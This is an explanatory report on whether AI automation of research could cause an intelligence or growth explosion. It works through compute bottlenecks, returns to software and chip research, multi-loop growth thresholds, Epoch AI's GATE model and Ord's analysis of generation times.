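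The dispute is therefore about how large an experiment must be to show whether an idea will work at full scale. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and further research might improve these predictions.

AI progress could speed up a lot even if compute is a bottleneck. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a formula that corresponds to σ of about 0.83. Under that formula, with unlimited AI labour and today's compute, progress would level off at about 30 times its current pace. If σ were close to zero, the maximum would be much lower.

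A good experiment would randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and compute. Compute wouldn't be much of a bottleneck if doubling labour alone achieved nearly as much as doubling both, but it would be if doubling labour alone achieved almost nothing. Labs would have to repeat the experiment with larger leading models to find out whether the need for compute grows with model size.

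Such a trial would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead of people, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Ho and Whitfill also want tests of how well ideas from small training runs carry over to large ones. Few organisations have enough compute to run those tests at full scale.

### Algorithms that need more compute

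Dividing growth rates to estimate r also ignores that some algorithms help more at larger scales. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without improvements from the past decade. An earlier study had estimated that algorithmic efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In the small models, the improvements they tested together raised efficiency only 7.9-fold. Other known improvements brought the total to less than 100-fold.

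Scale probably explains most of the difference. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM, an older kind of language model, to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their estimate of a typical compute budget for a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Estimated gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with early transformers | 352-fold |
| Balancing model size and training data better | 3.7-fold |
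| Other improvements | 2.6-fold |
| All combined | about 3,400-fold |

The new architecture and the better balance account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both help more as models get larger. The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the estimate relies on a long extrapolation. Still, the two changes account for most of the estimated gain even if the difference in scaling between LSTMs and transformers is 25% smaller or larger. The study also stops in 2023, so it leaves out most of the progress in reasoning and reinforcement learning.

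In a software-only explosion, compute would stay fixed, so the gains that depend on larger training runs would stop. Tadepalli's data include an estimate that the part of efficiency that doesn't depend on scale grew only about 9% a year. Dividing this by the growth in lab staff gives an r of about 0.1.

That figure is too pessimistic as a forecast. If a lab discovered something as good as the transformer today, it would get the full benefit at today's already very large scale and miss only the extra benefit from growing further. However, the lab might not recognise the discovery if the new design looked unimpressive in small tests.

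Another reason for caution, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that labs may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, labs would have more reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, and AI researchers could do the same.

Data could also limit software progress. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that software progress doesn't need ever more data, because part of that progress is learning the same thing from less. But it does need better data, and much of that now comes from human experts. Once AI surpasses them, it will have to produce better data than people can. That should be easier in AI research than in fields such as biology, where experiments are slow.

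### Is AI's help already strong enough?

Full automation isn't necessary for self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much AI would have to help research for progress to accelerate without more people or compute. Their condition multiplies the effects around the software loop:

r × (research gain per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of efficiency) > 1

Across past models, scores on the ECI, Epoch AI's capabilities index, rose about 6.5 points for each unit of growth in the natural logarithm of compute, or about 4.5 points per doubling. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling compute. They also estimate that efficiency and research effort have both been growing about 3-fold a year, which makes r equal to 1.

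For progress to accelerate, each one-point improvement in a model must therefore raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. If the increase is 15% and r is 1, efficiency also rises by 15%, which is enough to gain one more point, so the loop sustains itself without speeding up.

To estimate the actual productivity gain per point, the paper compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period, AI did not clearly make engineers more productive. More recently, Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that Claude had made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point. A one-point improvement would therefore lead to only 0.56 points of further improvement.

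Both the threshold and the result change a lot with r:

| r | Research gain needed per point | Further points gained at the 9% estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 1.9 | 8% | 1.07 |

Progress would accelerate by itself if r were above about 1.8, so at an r of 1.9, AI would already be helping enough for that to happen.

Not every published estimate of r fits this formula. Cunningham and colleagues divide growth in training efficiency by growth in all research inputs, including experimental compute. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 0.96 for OpenAI is the closest match to that definition. Their estimate of 1.89 has the right form but uses papers to measure effort. Eth and Davidson's lower figure of 0.5 already allows for limited compute. Cunningham and colleagues account for that limit in the research gain, so using Eth and Davidson's figure here would count the same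 bottleneck twice. The 0.5 in the table is better read as a case where ideas run out quickly.

Newer data could also raise or lower the estimate of r. If algorithmic efficiency is growing 10-fold a year, as Anson Ho estimated in February 2026, and research effort is still growing 3-fold, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%. But research effort may be growing faster too, which would lower r. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute spent on AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months.

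The 9% is probably too high as an average for the period. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff survey very likely overstated the benefit, and making people more productive doesn't speed up the experiments they are waiting for. The latest models could still have an effect well above the average. If one of the two doublings in the fourfold gain came from the last 4 of the 16 points, the recent gain would be 17% per point, just over the threshold. A lab could test this by giving similar teams successive models and measuring how much more research they complete with each.

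## What happens when the loops feed one another?

A software loop slightly too weak to keep AI progress accelerating on its own could still do so with help from the other loops. Better software makes AI workers cheaper to run, and some of those workers can do chip research. Better chips can run more AI workers, which improve the software further. Other AI workers make goods and services, which earns money for more chips.

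Forethought had already argued that several weak loops might together cause an explosion. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson and the economists Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek use an economic model to work out how strong the loops would have to be. In their calibration, growth explodes if AI does about 13% of the tasks in every part of the economy. The threshold is this low mainly because chip research has been unusually productive in the past and because the basic model has no bottlenecks.

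### Two technologies that help each other

The simplest version of the model has only software and hardware. Let S be the quality of AI software and H the amount of computing that each chip can do. Research on either technology gets harder as that technology advances, but it speeds up when the other one advances:

growth rate of S ∝ S^(−a) × H^p

growth rate of H ∝ H^(−b) × S^q

The exponents a and b measure diminishing returns, after allowing for any help that a technology gives to its own research. The exponents p and q measure the spillovers between the two. If a and b are both above zero, neither technology can keep accelerating alone. Together they can, provided that

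p × q > a × b

Suppose a and b are both 0.5, both spillovers are 0.4, and hardware improves by 1%. Software research speeds up by 0.4%, and software improves by 0.8% before its own diminishing returns cancel that speedup. This in turn improves hardware by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64%. Each trip around the loop produces a smaller improvement than the last, so growth slows. With spillovers of 0.6, software improves by 1.2% and hardware by 1.44%, so growth speeds up.

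The products confirm this, since 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 is below 0.25 and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 is above it. If both technologies start out doubling every year, they improve as follows:

| Years | Spillovers of 0.4 | Spillovers of 0.5 | Spillovers of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20-fold | 32-fold | 70-fold |
| 10 | 190-fold | 1,024-fold | 135,000-fold |
| 15 | 1,250-fold | 32,768-fold | infinite after 14.4 years |

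The spillovers don't have to be equal. Spillovers of 0.2 and 1.5 would also be enough, because their product is 0.3. But if AI gave no help to chip research, the product would be zero, and better chips couldn't cause an explosion however much they helped software.

The same idea applies to any number of technologies. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025), a set of slides on an early version of the model, arranges all the exponents in a matrix. Growth explodes if the matrix has an eigenvalue above 1, which means that some combination of improvements produces a larger round of the same improvements. In the example, the largest eigenvalue is 0.9 with the weaker spillovers and 1.1 with the stronger ones.

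### Adding the economic loop

Every economy already has a feedback loop in which output pays for machines and machines raise output. The loop fades quickly. In the 2025 slides, machines and other capital account for 40% of output, so 1% more capital raises output by only 0.4%. Labour accounts for the other 60%, and investment can't produce more people. But once AI can do some of their work, money can buy more labour in the form of chips.

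In the model, the supply of AI labour is software quality times the number of chips times the work each chip can do. Suppose this supply rises by 1%. Some of the increase goes into software research, where AI does a share f_S of the tasks, so total research effort rises by f_S percent. With returns to software research of r_S, software improves by r_S × f_S percent, and the same chips can supply that much more AI labour. Hardware research works the same way and adds r_H × f_H percent to the supply.

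AI also does a share f_Y of the work of producing goods and services. Labour's share of output, α, is 0.6, so production rises by α × f_Y percent at first. Part of the extra output goes into machines, which raise output again, and the total gain after all rounds of reinvestment is f_Y percent. Spending on chips rises by the same percentage.

The last term covers research on everything other than AI, from medicines to farming methods. This general research improves technology by r_A × f_A percent. The additional machines that follow bring the gain in output to r_A × f_A / α percent, which also pays for more chips. Growth explodes if these four effects add up to more than the 1% that started them:

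r_S × f_S + r_H × f_H + (r_A / α) × f_A + f_Y > 1

This condition can be met even if no single loop is above the threshold. It also explains why growth hasn't exploded already, since every f is zero without AI labour.

The shares need careful reading. A task counts towards f only if AI can do it in place of a person, so a chatbot that helps someone work faster doesn't qualify. The model combines people and AI with a standard economic formula, known as Cobb-Douglas:

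research effort = (human labour)^(1−f) × (AI labour)^f

If AI does 20% of the tasks, ten times as much AI labour multiplies research effort by 1.6, and a million times as much multiplies it by 16. Adding AI labour always increases research effort, even though people still do the other 80% of the tasks.

### How much automation would be enough?

Davidson and colleagues estimate the weight of each term from past research:

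| Where AI replaces people | Weight in the condition | Share needed if AI works nowhere else |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware research | 5 | 20% |
| Software research | about 1 | about 100% |
| Production | 1 | 100% |
| General research | 0.53 | not enough even at 100% |

The weights add up to 7.53, so if AI does the same share of tasks everywhere, the threshold is 1/7.53, or 13%. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate that a smaller share, 8%, would be enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for a wider audience. They also write that a task in hardware research matters about ten times as much as one in production. That seems to be a slip, since the weights give a factor of five for that comparison and nearly ten for hardware research over general research.

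A little automation in the other three areas greatly reduces the share of software research that AI would have to do. Software looks unpromising in the table because, without that automation, AI would have to do practically all of the research. If AI does 5% of the tasks in the other three areas, they contribute about 0.33 in total, and software research needs to supply only the remaining 0.67. AI would then have to do about two-thirds of the software research.

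The other loops could also make up for software improvements that run out quickly. Even if software alone can't cause an explosion, one might still be possible once AI starts helping with chips. If the returns to software research are 0.5, at the pessimistic end of published estimates, fully automating that research would fall well short of causing an explosion by itself, but adding 8% automation everywhere else would be enough.

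The result for production is consistent with a broader review of the economics by Trammell and Korinek. They find that fully automating production would dramatically raise economic growth, because machines could then make more machines. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone. In the newer model, fully automating production brings the total to exactly 1, so growth would be much faster but steady, and any contribution from research would make it accelerate. The two results aren't independent, because Korinek worked on both the review and the model.

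### From a threshold to a date

The condition determines whether growth explodes, but not when. To estimate when, Davidson and colleagues simulate the model from a starting point based on recent AI progress. The second column here applies the weights above to each case.

| AI's share of tasks | Left side of the condition | Years to the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | about 6 |
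| 20% everywhere | 1.51 | 9 |
| 80% of software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.13 | 16 |
| 15% everywhere | 1.13 | 16 |

A higher total can still mean a later explosion. Automating 20% of every sector exceeds the threshold by more than automating all of software research does, but the explosion takes three years longer. This is probably because software already improves much faster than chips or the economy as a whole, so a loop that relies mostly on software starts with faster growth.

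If AI took over all software research at the start of 2028, with 5% automation elsewhere, the simulated singularity would come around the start of 2034. If AI got stuck at 80% of software research, the singularity would come about ten years later, around 2044. This delay matters because the last fifth of the work may be the hardest to automate.

AI still seems to have some way to go. The total would be 0.59 if AI did 26% of all software research and 5% of the tasks elsewhere. The 26% is the share that Anthropic said AI completed with only high-level supervision in August 2026. But that figure comes from only one company, and work that still needs supervision doesn't quite meet the model's definition of automation. The figure also doesn't measure AI's share of chip research, which counts for five times as much.

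None of the dates in the table is a prediction that anything will become infinite. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted two thousand years of population data to a curve that reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. World population growth peaked within about a decade of their paper and has slowed ever since, so the date passed uneventfully. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) uses this case to introduce a problem that newer models of AI share. A model with no randomness gives a single date and can't show how uncertain that date is.

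The equations also make a singularity more likely than it needs to be. All of them are power laws, and a power law that grows faster than exponentially always reaches infinity at a finite date. Toby Ord gives a counterexample in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*:

dA/dt = A × log A

Under this equation, A eventually overtakes every exponential but is finite at every date. With only a few years of data on AI progress, it would be hard to distinguish this equation from a power law with an exponent slightly above 1. The six-year result supports the claim that growth could become very fast within several years more strongly than it supports any particular growth curve.

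### Is chip research really that productive?

The 13% threshold depends mostly on the weight of 5 given to hardware research. That weight comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied chips from 1971 to 2014. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or 21 to 22 times in all. Research effort rose about 18-fold, or slightly more than four doublings. Dividing the doublings in transistors by the doublings in research effort gives roughly 5.

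These data end before the AI boom, and more transistors don't translate directly into more AI computing per dollar, so recent returns could well be lower. Performance per dollar has improved about 1.35-fold a year over the longer run. If research effort has been growing 20% a year, which is only a guess, the same calculation gives returns of about 1.6.

| Returns to hardware research | Automation needed if equal everywhere | Automation needed in hardware research alone |
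|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 20% |
| 2.5 | 20% | 40% |
| 1.6 | 24% | 63% |
| 1 | 28% | 100% |

Software matters much less to this threshold. Halving the returns to software research, from 1 to 0.5, raises the threshold only from 13% to 14%. Most debate about intelligence explosions has focused on software, but a better estimate of the returns to chip research would do more to settle whether modest automation across the economy is enough.

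Even if the returns are still 5, AI might not achieve them in full. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by R&D spending, which pays for laboratories and equipment as well as people. AI that replaced the researchers would still need the equipment. Much of the work at TSMC and ASML also involves experiments on real silicon, so automating 20% of hardware research is harder than it sounds.

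### Investment and training

The simulations also depend on unrealistic investment rates. In the 2025 version of the model, a fixed share of output goes into chips every year, but real spending on AI chips has been rising much faster than output, with the large cloud companies increasing theirs by about 70% a year. Starting a simulation from today's pace therefore means treating a temporary surge as a permanent rate. The share of output going into chips is unlikely to stay where it is. It could keep rising for a few more years, or it could fall if investors lose patience.

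In the model, extra money also buys extra chips at the going price, however suddenly the orders arrive. Real chipmakers would run short of memory, packaging or factory space, and much of the money would go into higher prices. This weakens the economic loop most when growth is fastest, because buyers would then want the largest increases in chip supply.

The model also omits training. In it, doubling the number of chips doubles the number of AI workers, all with the same abilities, and nobody has to set chips aside to train better AI. Ord points out that models of this kind describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence.

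Leaving out training could make the forecast too slow or too fast. Better-trained AIs could do tasks that no number of weaker ones could, so Ord regards this kind of model as something of a lower bound. But training and experiments use chips that could otherwise run AI workers. In the 2025 equations, software research needs only labour, which assumes that experiments are never the bottleneck.

In an appendix, Davidson and colleagues include a slower calibration that delays the singularity. In a model like this, halving every rate of progress makes everything take twice as long, so six years become twelve. The thresholds don't change, because they depend on the returns to research and labour's share of output.

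### What bottlenecks do to the result

The most serious objection is to the formula that combines human and AI labour. Under Cobb-Douglas, adding AI labour can raise research effort without limit, even if AI does only 20% of the tasks. In real research, the remaining tasks might limit progress. If every project needs all its tasks in fixed proportions and AI does 20% of them for free, people can move to the other 80%, but output rises by at most 25%, however much AI labour is added.

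Most work probably lies between these extremes. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, for example, plentiful AI labour can partly make up for scarce human labour. Suppose that 1% more AI labour initially raises effort by 0.2%, as it does when f is 20%. After the supply of AI labour has grown tenfold, another 1% raises effort by only about 0.024%. If this happened in every sector, the left side of the condition would fall from 1.51 to 0.18. Growth would surge and then slow, even without a shortage of chips or ideas.

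Davidson and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening" and agree that such bottlenecks are important. They cite *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), in which the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti argue that weak links limit explosive growth. The 13% threshold and the six-year simulation both omit these bottlenecks.

They reply that AI's share of the tasks wouldn't stay at 20%. Each time AI takes over another task, it removes a bottleneck and creates a new use for the plentiful AI labour. They show that growth can still explode if AI takes over tasks quickly enough to offset the dampening.

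Without bottlenecks, growth would accelerate even if AI never automated more than 13% of tasks. An explosion is still possible with bottlenecks, but AI has to keep moving into new kinds of work, including the kinds that are hardest for it. A forecast then depends on how fast automation spreads, a rate that most of the simulations take as given.

The 13% figure is best treated as the threshold under favourable assumptions. Even if the real threshold is two or three times as high, the loops' effects add up, so AI that contributes modestly to chips, software and production at the same time could produce faster growth than an estimate of any one loop would suggest.

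### Epoch AI's GATE model

*GATE*, Epoch AI's 2025 model, covers much of the same ground but calculates how automation spreads. Its first part turns investment into effective compute. The second works out which tasks AI can do with that compute, and how many AI workers are available for each. In the third, people, AI and machines produce the world's output. An imaginary planner then divides that output between consumption, chips, other machines, and research on hardware and software, and the cycle begins again.

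In the model, training compute determines which tasks AI can do. The user chooses how much effective compute a training run needs to automate every task, and how many orders of magnitude earlier automation begins to spread. Epoch AI calls this difference the "FLOP gap". Suppose full automation takes 10^32 effective FLOP and the gap is four orders of magnitude. AI then starts taking over more tasks at 10^28, and each further tenfold increase automates a quarter of the work that people were still doing at that point. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the transition takes 3.4 years, or almost seven if the gap is eight orders of magnitude.

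Developers can partly make up for a shortage of training compute by letting a model think for longer. In one of Epoch AI's examples, running a model with 100 times as much compute improves its abilities as much as a training run 10 times as large. But the lab has to spend the extra thinking compute every time it runs the model, whereas it trains the model only once. It therefore has to weigh having AI that can do more tasks against having more AI workers for the tasks AI can already do.

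In Davidson and colleagues' model, AI workers do research, so adding more of them speeds it up directly, whereas in *GATE*, progress in software and hardware depends on how much money the planner spends on research. If millions of AI researchers became available tomorrow at almost no cost, research in *GATE* wouldn't speed up until the research budget grew. Software progress can therefore speed up further research only through the economy, which makes *GATE* a poor tool for judging whether software progress alone could become explosive. Epoch AI chose this approach to avoid tracking human and AI researchers separately, and expects spending to become a better measure of research effort as AI takes over more of the work.

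*GATE* is more realistic about chips. Buying them faster raises the price of each one:

cost = Q / (χ × a × H) × [(1 + a × x)^χ − 1]

Q is the existing stock of computing power, H is how much computing a dollar buys, and x is the amount added in a year as a multiple of the stock. The constants a and χ control how steeply costs rise, and Epoch AI considers values of χ above 2. With χ at 3 and a at 1, adding as much computing power as already exists costs 2.3 times the normal price per unit, and adding twice as much costs 4.3 times. A planner who wants growth as fast as today's therefore has to pay well above the normal price.

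About 30% of the computing stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Better software takes effect sooner than better hardware because it improves every chip already in use. Advances in hardware reach only new chips, so the benefit of chip research depends on how fast companies replace their equipment.

Growth in *GATE* can't become infinite, because the user can set ceilings for software and hardware, and progress slows as it approaches them. If software can improve by 12 orders of magnitude, the ceiling alone halves its growth rate after six. The Earth's ability to shed heat limits the computing stock to 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year. That is about 300 million times what the world's AI chips could do at the end of 2025, so the limit has no practical effect on the early 2030s.

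The planner probably invests more than companies would, because it counts all the benefits of research to the whole world, while a company counts only those it can sell. Epoch AI warns that this could bias the results substantially upwards and lets users reduce the returns the planner sees. Another option makes the planner unsure whether automation will eventually cover every task or stop at some point. It then invests more cautiously and learns the answer only as larger training runs succeed or fail to automate more tasks.

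*GATE* leaves out technological progress unrelated to AI. That progress has the smallest of the four weights in Davidson and colleagues' condition, so adding it to *GATE* would probably change the timing less than letting AI do the research on software and chips.

Epoch AI built *GATE* as an interactive tool, and its paper gives no single date to compare with the six-year simulation. The charts show example paths for training runs, automation, investment and consumption. A small FLOP gap makes automation arrive abruptly, while a large gap or steep costs for new chips can spread it over decades. *GATE* also moves forward one year at a time, so a software-driven explosion that lasted three months would fall inside a single step.

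## How do delays inside a loop limit its speed?

Unlike *GATE*, most models of AI progress are smooth, so each improvement starts helping with the next as soon as it exists. Real improvements arrive in steps. For example, a better training method doesn't speed up research until a lab has spent months training a model with it. The generation time is the time it takes to go once around a feedback loop. Toby Ord, of Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, took the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, and made it central to his 2026 paper *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

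### Smooth growth and growth in steps

In the usual smooth equation, dA/dt = k × A^p, A reaches infinity in a finite time whenever p is above 1, because each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. If p is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so all the doublings together take only twice as long as the first. If p is 1.1, each takes 93% as long as the one before, and the total is about 15 times the first.

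In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), the roboticist Hans Moravec found that moving the exponent closer to 1 postpones the singularity but does not remove it. Starting from A = 1 with k = 1, A reaches infinity at time 1 if the exponent is 2, at time 10 if 1.1, and at time 100 if 1.01. Multiplying A by its logarithm instead avoids the singularity, but Moravec found that squaring the logarithm brings it back. Smooth equations therefore leave little room between exponential and singular growth.

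The gap becomes much wider if improvements come in steps. Suppose one trip around the loop takes a year and adds A² to A:

A after the next trip = A + A²

In the stepped version, A starts at 1 and rises over the next five years to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. The smooth version, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity at the end of the first year, when the stepped version has only doubled. The smooth version lets an improvement made in January help with research in February, even though the model that contains it won't be ready until December. The stepped version grows much faster than an exponential, but it can't reach infinity in a finite number of steps because each step adds a finite amount.

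Smooth equations describe a feedback loop well when its steps are very short. If a microphone stands 30 metres from the speaker it feeds, the sound gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, and Ord notes that people often don't hear steps that short. In AI's feedback loops, a step can take anywhere from seconds, for an agent that rewrites its own instructions, to decades, for a new way of printing chips.

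### What a singularity requires

Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive trips around the loop, and let ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ and so on be the gains in capability from each. According to Ord's theorem, growth is singular if and only if

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite

The first requirement, which Ord calls the Zeno condition, is that the times for successive trips around the loop have a finite sum. If they add up to four years, for example, the loop goes around infinitely often in that time. The second requirement is that the gains never run out. When both hold, capability has passed every finite level by the end of year 4. If the times don't have a finite sum, only finitely many trips fit before any given date, so capability is still finite on that date, however large the gain from each trip.

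A loop can grow without limit in a finite time even if each trip around it adds the same amount, provided the trips get shorter quickly enough. Halving the length of each trip is quick enough. If the first trip takes one year, the total time never exceeds two years. It is slightly too slow if the second trip takes a half as long as the first, the third a third as long, the fourth a quarter and so on. The total time then passes 4 years after 31 trips and 10 years after about 12,000, and it keeps rising without limit.

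The theorem doesn't show which loop is faster in practice. If each of those 12,000 trips doubled capability, capability after ten years would be far beyond any physical limit, yet its growth would not be singular. A loop whose nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds 1/n to capability would be singular, but it would add only about 10 in the first decade and reach infinity after about a century.

For a forecast of the 2030s, the doubling time is more useful:

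doubling time = generation time / log₂(factor gained per trip)

If each trip around the loop doubles capability, halving the length of each trip has the same effect as making each trip quadruple capability. Matching a second halving would take a 16-fold gain per trip, and matching a third would take a 256-fold gain. The size of the gains still matters, because a three-month loop produces 16-fold growth a year if each trip doubles capability and 10,000-fold growth if each trip multiplies it by ten.

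Forecasters usually report doubling times, which can fall towards zero without a singularity. In the earlier example with yearly steps, the average doubling time falls from a year on the first trip around the loop to about five weeks on the fifth, but every trip still takes a year.

### Solomonoff's example

The best-known example of a shrinking generation time comes from Ray Solomonoff, one of the first AI researchers. In Ord's version, computers take two years to double in speed. AI then takes over the research that makes them faster. After the first doubling, the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months, then three months, and so on:

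2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, traces these numbers to a 1996 article by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Chalmers adds that if each generation were also 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence would exceed every finite level within the four years. That fits Ord's theorem, since a modest gain is enough if the trips around the loop are short enough.

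The original model, in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), used smooth equations and assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years. If a year's budget could buy, at the starting price, as much computing capacity as the whole human computer science community had, the singularity came after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it took 11.1 years, and with a hundredth it took 21.5. Solomonoff warned that infinities like this usually show that the equations no longer hold, and expected growth of at least 100-fold in the 11-year case.

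Now suppose that no doubling in the simpler example can take less than three months. The first four doublings are unaffected and are done after three and three-quarter years. The fifth takes three months instead of six weeks, so computers are 32 times as fast at the end of year 4. From then on, their speed doubles four times a year, which is steady growth of 16-fold per year.

| Shortest possible doubling | Gain by year 4 | Yearly growth after that | Gain by year 6 |
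|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 16-fold | 4-fold | 256-fold |
| 3 months | 32-fold | 16-fold | about 8,000-fold |
| 1 month | 64-fold | about 4,000-fold | about a billion-fold |
| No limit | infinite | none | none |

The minimum time per cycle has little effect until the loop reaches it, after which the loop can't speed up any further. Even a six-month minimum is too optimistic for chips, since design alone took nine months for OpenAI's Jalapeño. A minimum of a few months is more plausible for software.

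### From human speed to machine speed

Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. The loops that take seconds change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. An agent could redesign its own scaffolding over and over, but with the same model inside, the improvements would probably soon run out. If every loop has a minimum length, and each trip improves capability by about the same percentage, an explosion would have four phases:

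- **Human-speed exponential.** People do the research, and capability grows at a steady percentage rate.
- **Acceleration.** AI does more and more of the work, trips around the loop get shorter, and the growth rate rises.
- **Machine-speed exponential.** AI does all the work, but the trips can't get any shorter. Growth is steady again, at a much higher rate.
- **Plateau.** Capability approaches some limit and growth fades.

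Super-exponential models could describe the acceleration phase well and then fail badly when growth plateaus. The plateau might come well before AI reaches the limits of intelligence. For example, neural networks may be less efficient than the best possible design, or some skills may require training data that nobody has.

Forethought separately estimates that software could still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude once AI has automated the research. At 16-fold growth a year, that improvement would take 5 to 13 years. If each three-month trip around the loop brought a tenfold gain instead, it would take 18 months to 4 years. A minimum generation time therefore doesn't guarantee a slow explosion. Ord also points out that even a constant tenfold speedup would bring a decade's worth of progress every year.

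Ord told Rob Wiblin in a July 2026 interview that AI's work on AI probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. This is his judgement about how AI research will go, and it doesn't follow from the theorem.

### Does training time set the floor?

Training takes about three months, which makes it the obvious candidate for a minimum delay in the software loop. A singularity would require training runs to get shorter, but the trend in Epoch AI's data is towards longer ones. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates how much retraining would slow the loop.

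The paper's central guess is that, without retraining, software efficiency has to double about five times before progress becomes twice as fast. With retraining, a lab also has to halve the length of its training runs, which it can do by using one extra doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the compute. Progress then doubles in speed after about six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. If one doubling would otherwise have been enough, retraining raises the number to two, so it has the largest proportional effect on the fastest explosions.

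Forethought also ran a simple simulation with longer delays. In it, AI takes over research suddenly, when software efficiency is doubling roughly once a month, about ten times faster than in early 2025. The lab uses half its compute for research and the other half to keep training its current model. The table shows how many months pass before capability becomes infinite in the simulation.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run took 30 days | First run took 100 days |
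|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The 100-day column makes most sense if automation takes the lab by surprise. When software efficiency doubles every month, the earlier formula for the best length of a training run gives only about six weeks. A lab that expected the acceleration would already have shortened its runs, so its delay would probably be closer to 30 days.

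All the simulations end at infinity because training time in them can shrink without limit. With Ord's floor, they would end in steady growth. It's hard to say where that floor is. Cutting a 90-day run to one day would use up six or seven doublings of efficiency, and the 6 to 16 orders of magnitude available equal 20 to 53 doublings, so a lab would have enough. But some steps in training have to happen one after another, and Forethought concedes that retraining could slow an explosion much more if labs can't split the work across enough chips.

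The final training run is also only part of the loop. Before it, companies run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data, and train models that they never release (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). Even if the final run took no time, this work would still delay a new model.

Labs can avoid some retraining by improving the models they already have. Forethought's examples include fine-tuning, better tools, better prompts, and ways to run a model more cheaply. Forethought thinks these quick improvements could allow a very fast intelligence explosion, but it didn't include them in its simulations with retraining.

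Changes to a finished model may not be enough to keep progress accelerating. The estimated gain from selected changes, 5 to 30 times more effective compute, amounts to between two and five doublings. If it takes five doublings to make progress twice as fast, those changes would at most double the pace once. AI researchers might find many more such improvements, but Ord doubts that they could keep finding them without changing the underlying model.

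### Why past growth can't settle the question

Accelerating growth doesn't show that a singularity lies ahead. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and stays finite at every date. Slow growth doesn't rule out a singularity either, because the loop might speed up later. Both sums in the theorem depend on every future trip around the loop, which past data don't include.

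In Solomonoff's example, the cases with different floors are identical for the first three years. During that time, an observer could tell them apart only by knowing how much shorter the loop could get.

Ord still counts increasing returns from improvements, over the range that researchers can measure, as some evidence for an explosion. But near the threshold, tiny differences change the outcome, and measurements of AI capability are rough. This is a serious problem because most estimates of the returns to software research are close to the threshold.

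Von Foerster's population forecast failed even with nearly two thousand years of data. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, a mathematical biologist interviewed by Gibbs (2026) points out that the original paper gave a margin of five and a half years either way. That margin allowed for errors in fitting the curve, but not for population growth leaving the curve. Rocha (2026) says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* that von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to take effect first.

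Ord suggests that governments could require leading labs to report their generation times, particularly for initial training and for the reinforcement learning that follows. Chan and colleagues want companies to report the pace of AI progress and how much of their research AI does, and propose a speed limit on the growth of capabilities. Generation times would be a useful addition to these reports because a high pace could come from short loops or from large gains on each trip around the loop, and only the loop times would show whether a lab was being held back by a minimum loop time.

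### Singularities that come from the measure

Some measures of AI can go to infinity without anything dramatic happening. Suppose an AI's success rate on a set of tasks rises by two percentage points a year:

| Year | Success rate | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 1 | 92% | 12.5 |
| 2 | 94% | 16.7 |
| 3 | 96% | 25 |
| 4 | 98% | 50 |
| 5 | 100% | infinite |

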